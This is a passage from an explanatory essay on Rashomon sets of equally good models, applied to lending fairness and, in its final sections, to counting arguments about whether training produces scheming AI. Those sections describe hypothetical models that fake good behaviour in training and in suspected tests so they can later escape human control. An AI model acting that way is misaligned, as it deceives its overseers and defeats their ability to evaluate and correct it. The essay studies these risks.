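| The world | A higher income makes people likelier to repay | Representative data, and an experiment or assumptions about unmeasured causes |
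| What training usually produces | Most runs of the lender's training program count income in applicants' favour | A random sample of runs |
| The alternatives | An equally accurate tree that ignores postcode was available | One example to prove it, or a search of the whole set to disprove it |

When a claim is about the world, the model is only a means of learning about it. Chen and colleagues took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response that was the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. The lasso, which tends to keep only one of several correlated inputs, missed some of the 40. The observational method shares credit among correlated genes, so ranking genes by it recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the interventional method. The interventional method improved when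 the researchers replaced the lasso with the elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs.

A biologist choosing genes for further tests therefore shouldn't care much which of several correlated genes one model uses. But sharing credit among correlated genes also gives credit to genes that have no effect and are only correlated with a cause. This produces a good list of candidates, but only an experiment can show which of them are causes.

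Fisher and colleagues work out when reliance on a variable does measure a causal effect. Take a yes-or-no treatment that half of people get, such as payment reminders for borrowers, and suppose it changes everyone's outcome by the same amount $\tau$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance that remains unexplained, the true average-outcome function relies on the treatment by

$$1+\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

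If reminders cut arrears by two days and the remaining variance is 4, the true function's reliance on reminders is 1.5. This requires that no unmeasured factor affects both who gets reminders and who pays late, and that every kind of borrower has some chance of getting a reminder and some chance of not getting one. The true function also may not be in anyone's Rashomon set. Agreement among good models doesn't establish that it is, or that the other two conditions hold.

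*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines a set of good explanations instead of good models. An explanation belongs to the set if adding it to a model's inputs gives near-best predictions and it is close enough to the true explanation. An analyst can measure how good the predictions are but usually not how close the explanation is to the true one, so an analyst who says an explanation belongs to the set already assumes much of what a claim about the world would have to prove.

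Claims about training depend on how often the training program produces each kind of model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, since another training run could produce a model that works differently inside. This is a serious objection to a claim about what training produces, but not to an explanation of why this model refused an applicant. The paper's method fixes a list of concepts before training and makes every model compute its output through them. All the models share that structure by design, so nobody has to search for exceptions.

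Without such a design, sampled runs can still support a claim about a deployed model if that model is also a random run of the same program. Suppose that a share $q$ of runs lack some property. The chance that 99 sampled runs all have it and the deployed one doesn't is $q(1-q)^{99}$, which is at most about 0.4% for any $q$. So a lender could expect to be wrong in this way at most once in about 270 attempts, without searching the whole set. The calculation doesn't apply if the lender picked the deployed model for some special quality, because the model is then no longer a random run.

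### Errors that all the good models share

Models trained on the same records can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose that 30% of all applicants from one postcode would default, compared with 10% elsewhere. For years, loan officers approved only the few people from that postcode who impressed them at interview, and only 5% of those defaulted. The lender recorded nothing from the interviews and never learned whether the people it refused would have defaulted, so the postcode looks unusually safe in its data. Every accurate tree may then count the postcode in an applicant's favour, and more records from the same officers would only strengthen the agreement.

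The claim about borrowers is false here, but the claim about the deployed system is still correct. If all the good trees favour the postcode and the deployed tree is one of them, it favours the postcode too. To discover the mistake about borrowers, the lender needs data collected differently, for example by approving a small random group of applicants and seeing who repays.

The model class can also cause shared errors, if no model in it can represent the right rule. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, look for cases whose recorded outcome none of the good models can predict. Such a case may be a recording error, bad luck or a sign that the class is too simple, and the models' unanimity doesn't show which. Haghighat and colleagues also use separate validation data to find regions where some of the models are biased, then correct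 those models to reduce disagreement. A lender that deploys a corrected model has to measure its loss again and check whether it still belongs to the model class, since a correction can take a model out of the original Rashomon set.

### Showing that a better model was available

Finding one equally accurate model that is simpler or fairer than the deployed one proves that such a model existed, so even an incomplete sample of good models may be enough. Proving that none existed requires a complete search, because strict consensus must hold that every good model is at least as complicated or unfair as the deployed one. Examining the deployed model alone can't establish either claim.

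Rudin and colleagues think the possibility of such proofs should change policy. On FICO's loan data, they took about eight seconds to find a tree with seven leaves that is right about 72% of the time, similar to boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network. The organisers of the competition that released the data had thought no understandable model would be accurate enough. Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions with noisy outcomes should use understandable models by default, unless nobody can build one. They also argue that searching a Rashomon set for its fairest member can verify whether a fairer model of similar accuracy exists.

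The seven-leaf tree shows that a simple model was available, but it doesn't explain the neural network. Rudin and colleagues also make this distinction. A finished model's outputs have none of the noise of real loan outcomes, so there may be no simple model that imitates them closely. Rudin and colleagues' point about verification is also limited, because a fairer tree proves that a fairer model exists, but a fairer network could still exist even if a complete list of trees contains no fairer tree.

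Under the US disparate impact doctrine, a lender, employer or landlord can be liable for a practice that gives groups different access to opportunities, even one that serves a real business need, if a less discriminatory practice would also serve that need. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, note that Executive Order 14281 tells federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but argue that the law is unchanged.

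They measured how much unfairness a developer could remove by choosing a different model within the Rashomon set. They used the widest possible class of models, in which any list of yes-or-no predictions for the people in a data set counts as a model. Their benchmark predicts the more likely outcome for each person. If someone has a probability $p$ of a good outcome, predicting the opposite of the benchmark for that person adds $|2p-1|$ expected errors. This is 0.8 for someone with a 90% chance of repaying, but 0.04 for someone with a 48% chance.

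This is why a lender can sometimes close a gap in approval rates with little loss of accuracy. Suppose it approves 70% of 700 men and 60% of 300 women. Approving 30 more women closes the gap. If each of them has a 48% chance of repaying, approving them adds 1.2 expected errors among the 1,000 applicants, or 0.12 percentage points. Dai and colleagues' method finds the changes that close the gap with the fewest added errors, which may also include refusing some men close to the cut-off.

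Completely closing the gap in favourable predictions between two groups lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German credit data and a set of health records, and by slightly more than 2 points on US census data about incomes. Models drawn at random from the same Rashomon sets were much less fair than the fairest one. On the German data, with a tolerance of 2 points, taking the fairest of 40 random models would reduce the gap by about 46%. On the health records, random draws from the whole Rashomon set achieved little, though draws from linear models alone did better. A developer who considers only accuracy is therefore unlikely to end up with one of the fairer models.

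These results show what is possible when a developer can change any prediction. Ordinary training may never reach some of these models, although Dai and colleagues reply that a developer could get the same effect by adjusting the cut-offs after training. The fairest models in effect apply a separate cut-off to each group, and legal scholars disagree about whether a lender may use group membership this way. The probabilities treated as true were estimates from a fitted model, but a second kind of model gave similar results.

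Whether such a model counts as an alternative also depends on the definition. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better on at least one of these measures. If the deployed model already made the best possible prediction for everyone, no alternative could meet this definition, apart from exact ties, and none of the gains that Dai and colleagues found would count, but a real lender's model is rarely that good. The paper's statistical test starts from the hypothesis that no alternative exists. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence for an alternative, but failing to reject it may only mean that there was too little data.

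A lender that wants to comply also needs to know when it may stop looking. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, consider a lender that keeps rerunning one randomised training program and retains the model with the smallest gap between groups. After $t$ models, where $t$ is at least 2, the chance that the next one improves on the best so far is at most

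$$1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this limit holds at every $t$, so the lender can decide when to stop as it goes. With $\delta$ at 5%, the limit is 11% after 61 models and 1% after 1,001. If the smallest gap so far is 5 percentage points, the next model can't reduce it by more than 5 points, so the expected improvement is at most about 0.6 points after 61 models and 0.05 after 1,001. Because lenders measure gaps on finite data, Hays and colleagues also have to assume that luck contributes at least as much, on average, to the best score so far as it would to the next best score.

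In tests on credit, employment and mortgage data with three kinds of model, the actual improvement was much smaller than this limit. After about 60 models, each new one brought an average gain of only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several tests the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. This gives a lender good grounds to stop rerunning that program. It isn't evidence that no fairer model exists, because rerunning the program doesn't test other model classes, other inputs or methods that pursue fairness directly. Dai and colleagues found a large difference between random models and the fairest ones, which suggests that a lender could satisfy this rule and still miss a much fairer model.

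## Inferring a model's goals from how many candidates there are

The lender's auditor could conclude nothing about how the deployed tree used postcode, because the good trees disagreed about it. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI do draw a conclusion when the candidate models differ. They argue that a trained model probably has goals its developers don't want, because most of the models that could do well in training would have such goals. This inference resembles majority consensus, and it works only if training picks each kind of model roughly in proportion to how many models of that kind there are.

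### Carlsmith's argument

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI system might perform well in training to gain power later. He calls such a system a schemer. It would know that it was in training and would earn a high reward, the score that training tries to raise, so that training would not change its goals before it could escape human control.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training task. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It must want gold coins during the task, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything over the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because each goal gives it the same reason to collect coins for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so, other things being equal, we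 should expect training to produce a schemer.

The models with a near-maximum reward form a Rashomon set, and the claim is that schemers make up most of that set. That claim assumes that scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals, which Carlsmith doubts. Training might keep changing a schemer's goals even while it cooperates with training, and AI systems with other goals might be the ones that gain power. The count must therefore exclude any goal for which scheming isn't a good strategy.

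Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the argument from a hazy one. The strict version draws its conclusion directly from the number of candidates, which assumes that training is equally likely to pick any high-reward model. He finds this assumption hard to justify. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten at a Mexican one because he prefers the food, and training may likewise favour a whole class of models. Training could also offset a very large majority. If there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and one step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, then 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio. A large training run may have over a million steps.

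Carlsmith gives most weight to the hazy version. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled, and that he may find it persuasive partly because people around him take scheming seriously. Much of his overall estimate is still based on it. He thinks there is about a 25% chance that standard training on long real-world tasks would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

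He also thinks training might work against schemers. They have to work out how a high reward serves their goals and watch for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning may lower their reward. A schemer's goal can be simpler, which helps if training favours simplicity, but Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would also need to understand such concepts anyway to pretend to be aligned.

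### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. A network that has memorised its training data can do anything on new cases, whereas one that generalises has to get them right. Far more functions therefore memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that fails on new cases.

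Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so roughly $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all 992 sums right. Only about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of these also gets at least half of the other pairs right, yet trained networks learn to add.

Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made "poisoned" networks by rewarding them during training for errors on a separate set of cases. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new cases. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinary network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

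Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability unless we have reason to favour some. Its results depend on how one describes the outcomes, just as the Rashomon ratio for the drug depended on whether the coordinate was a half-life or a rate. Some philosophers would still allow the rule for whatever is most fundamental in explaining an outcome. Belrose and Pope answer that goals aren't fundamental in a neural network. In their view, training produces many habits for different situations, and a goal is a description people may apply to those habits afterwards. If so, training doesn't select a goal from a list of candidates.

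They reject the hazy version for the same reason, since a hazy argument for overfitting would once have seemed just as sensible. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Replies

The overfitting example refutes arguments based on counting functions, but it is weak evidence about scheming. Our evidence that trained networks generalise is that they do well on held-out cases, and a competent schemer would do well on those too.

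Carlsmith replies by extending the story of Bob. Suppose the town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob played golf last week. Counting would have wrongly suggested that he went to the cinema, but that tells us little about where he ate. To apply the lesson of overfitting to scheming, one would have to name a property that training favours, that generalising networks have and that schemers lack. Simplicity, an obvious candidate, may not qualify, because schemers may have simple goals. Carlsmith adds that good evidence about what training favours would matter far more than the merits of counting, and that he would happily give counting less attention if such evidence existed.

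Belrose and Pope suggest that scheming is less likely because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. This is the right kind of argument, but they only sketch it. Useful language models also have to react sharply to small cues, such as the word "not" in an instruction, so the tendency can't be strong enough to rule out all abrupt changes.

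Another reply comes from Evan Hubinger, who had presented an earlier version of the counting argument. He argues that a valid version counts algorithms, or the settings of the weights that implement them, rather than functions. Suppose that a program is a string of 20 bits. If a simple function fixes only eight of them, the other 12 can have any values, so $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ programs compute it. A complicated function that fixes 18 bits has only four programs. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions, and if simple functions tend to generalise, it correctly predicts that networks will too. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, concludes that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are two forms of the same argument.

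This makes the method defensible but doesn't establish the conclusion. If scheming is advantageous, more goals clearly lead to scheming than not. But whether more settings of the weights produce schemers than non-schemers is an empirical question, and nobody has counted them. Hubinger himself accepts that it is hard to infer a property like deception from statistics about random weights.

Another commenter on the essay cites a video-game experiment. An agent whose training levels always had a coin at the right-hand end learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although astronomically many unwanted rules also fitted the new episodes. Byrnes doubts that this bears on scheming, because such an agent is far too limited to scheme. The experiment does show that a small change in the training data can lead training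 to avoid a vast number of unwanted candidates.

### Whether training picks models by volume

Since weights are continuous, the relevant count is a volume. Let $V_S$ be the volume of all settings of the weights that earn a high reward and produce a schemer, and $V_N$ the volume of those that earn a high reward and don't. Let $b_S$ and $b_N$ be the probability per unit of volume that training ends in each group. Then

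$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{V_S}{V_N}\times\frac{b_S}{b_N}$$

The strict argument assumes that the volume ratio, $V_S/V_N$, is large and that the selection ratio, $b_S/b_N$, is close to 1. Nobody has measured either ratio for schemers, but researchers have tested whether volume predicts training outcomes for measurable properties, mainly accuracy on new cases. The volume hypothesis is the idea that networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the volume.

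*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared random drawing with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to lower the loss on a few examples. The researchers trained a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used the same 10,000 images and new starting weights, and stopped when the network made no training errors. They recorded each trained network's answers for 100 other images and treated each distinct list of answers as a function. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible lists.

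For comparison, they drew a million functions from the Bayesian distribution that results from choosing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. Sampling this way directly would take far too long, so they used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random drawing. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each sample, and the two probabilities for each of these functions were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other data, network designs and variants of SGD, along with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

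This is good evidence that volume strongly influences where training ends. But the experiment treats two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 images, so it would not distinguish a schemer from an honest model that gave the same answers. A factor of ten is negligible compared with $10^{30}$, but it matters for the probabilities in this debate, since multiplying the odds by ten turns a 1% chance into a 9% chance.

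Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew weights at random instead of relying on the infinite-width approximation. They collected 2,000 networks that classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 perfectly. On new images, these networks averaged about 83% accuracy, while networks trained by SGD averaged 96.3%. An earlier study had found hardly any difference, but Peleg and Hein traced this to its unusually large starting weights, which caused SGD to stall early. Networks that generalise well are therefore a small part of those that fit the 16 images, but SGD still finds them.

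With more data, the result can be the opposite. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* that the networks that fill most of the low-loss volume generally did better on new data than those found by SGD, especially among narrow networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Each weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so the volume is a count of weight settings. Even the smallest network has 75,958 weights, which gives too many settings to count one by one, so their program moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Whenever it reaches a combination of training and test accuracy, it adds a penalty that makes returning there less likely. Once it visits all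 the combinations about equally often, the penalties show how many settings have each one.

These are the test accuracies for the smallest network, comparing the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data with the average after gradient descent:

| Training images | Digits, random fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
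| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. The deeper and wider networks mostly followed this pattern, although the advantage grew again for one deeper network between 300 and 600 digits. If the trend continues, volume should predict training results more accurately on large data sets.

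The number of settings drops rapidly on either side of the most common accuracy, so nearly all the settings that fit the 600 digits get about 75% of new ones right. Gradient descent found settings that get 88.5% right, which random drawing would almost never find. So the selection ratio can be enormous for a property that training favours, even when the average results differ by only 13.5 points. If training selected as strongly for or against scheming, a large majority of schemers by volume would not show whether the trained model was a schemer.

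Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared the volumes around networks trained on a small part of a data set with those around networks trained on more of it. All the networks fitted the small part. To measure each volume, they moved the network's weights in 500 random directions until the loss on the small part passed a limit. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the networks trained only on the small part had larger volumes, but those trained on more data did far better on new data. Training on little data thus tends to miss better solutions that occupy less volume. On a simple two-dimensional classification task and on modular arithmetic, training sometimes ended in the smaller regions, and Fan and colleagues describe the overall bias towards larger volumes as modest.

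### The chance of drawing one network at random

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights would produce a particular trained network, or one that behaves almost identically. Starting from the trained weights, they move in a random direction until the network's output probabilities differ from the original's by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.014 bits. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to calculate the size of the region of near-identical networks. They then weight this region by the distribution used to set the starting weights for training.

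A few long directions account for nearly all the volume, and random directions almost always miss them, so the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by concentrating on directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, using information that common training algorithms already store.

For a Pythia language model with 31 million weights, the estimated chance is one in $10^{3.6\times10^{8}}$, a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image network to do badly on new cases, as Goldstein's group had done. It had a smaller volume than a normal one, which fits the volume hypothesis. They think the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training is equivalent to random drawing, is probably false. They find it reasonable to hold a weaker form, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region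 is proportional to the region's volume, but training can favour some points within the region over others.

Such estimates can't yet be used to calculate the volume ratio for schemers. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their estimates are. Showing that one such network is ten times as likely as another would require exponents accurate to about one part in 360 million. Calculating the total volume of schemers would also require adding up many separate regions that nobody has located.

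Comparing two networks may be more useful. The poisoned network had a detectably smaller volume even on training data where both networks behaved alike, and Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume will eventually help to detect scheming. Such a test would measure one model, and its result wouldn't depend on how many other models could have done equally well.

### From possible schemers to this model

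If even one possible schemer would earn a near-maximum reward, a high reward doesn't rule out scheming. The strict consensus of the good models then doesn't include "this model is not a schemer", whether schemers are 1% of them or 99%. Carlsmith's argument supports this much, provided that scheming earns a high reward and a network can learn it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that several goals can fit the same training rewards. Which one a model learns depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour one solution over others that fit equally well. The paper considers three factors behind this kind of deceptive behaviour and treats the emergence of unwanted long-term goals as the most uncertain.

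Developers can't assume that a model's goals are harmless either. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) concluded that an argument for deploying a system safely couldn't, at the time, rest mainly on the model's having no harmful goals, because there was little agreement on how to show that. It recommended relying mostly on evidence that the model is unable to scheme or that safeguards would prevent harm. A system can also be designed to act on the possibility that some candidates are bad, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does by asking for help when its models disagree.

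Counting candidates can't show that a particular model is a schemer. Even if schemers filled 99% of the high-reward volume, the chance of getting one would be 99% only if training were equally likely to land anywhere in that volume. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at 25%, and Belrose and Pope put it at 0.1%, but no measurement of the number or volume of schemers supports either estimate.

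*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position. In the comments, its author grants that counts are some evidence, but gives them less weight the less they resemble how developers train systems. For example, most possible DNA for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would presumably give it no legs, yet natural selection produced many clever animals with legs. One commenter replies that friendly goals are a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of counting that doesn't build in detailed information about them. That is a good reason not to assume a system will be friendly by default. But training does add detailed information, and the dispute is about whether it adds enough of the right kind.

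### Testing the model directly

Researchers can instead test what the trained model does when given a chance to pursue a hidden goal. If it deceives its developers to gain power, it doesn't matter how many honest models would have scored as well in training.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a scheming model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Passing a test is therefore strong evidence against scheming only if a scheming model would probably have mistaken the test for ordinary use.

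Suppose a schemer suspects it is being tested in 95% of its tests, behaves well in those, and gives itself away in the rest. Someone who thought a model had a 25% probability of being such a schemer would lower that only to 24% after one good result. A hundred independent good results would lower it to about 0.2%. But results from tests of the same kind are unlikely to be independent, since a model that recognises one such test may recognise them all.

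Suspecting a test is also different from being able to recognise one. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), whose author works full time on testing whether models behave as their developers intend, argues that the most advanced models are not very aware of being evaluated and that people misread some of their behaviour as awareness. A model's ability to recognise tests depends on how much more often it is suspicious in them than in ordinary use. If the imagined schemer also suspected a test in 90% of real cases, its suspicion would hardly help it tell the two apart, and it would behave well in most of its real work.

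*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't have to look realistic. Researchers train the model further on invented documents to convince it that there is no effective oversight, which gives it a reason to act on any preferences it has been hiding. They don't need to read its reasoning or intervene in its internals. However, the extra training alters the weights, so the result describes the altered copy. Applying it to the original requires evidence that the training didn't create or remove those preferences. Good behaviour is also reassuring only if the model believed the documents.
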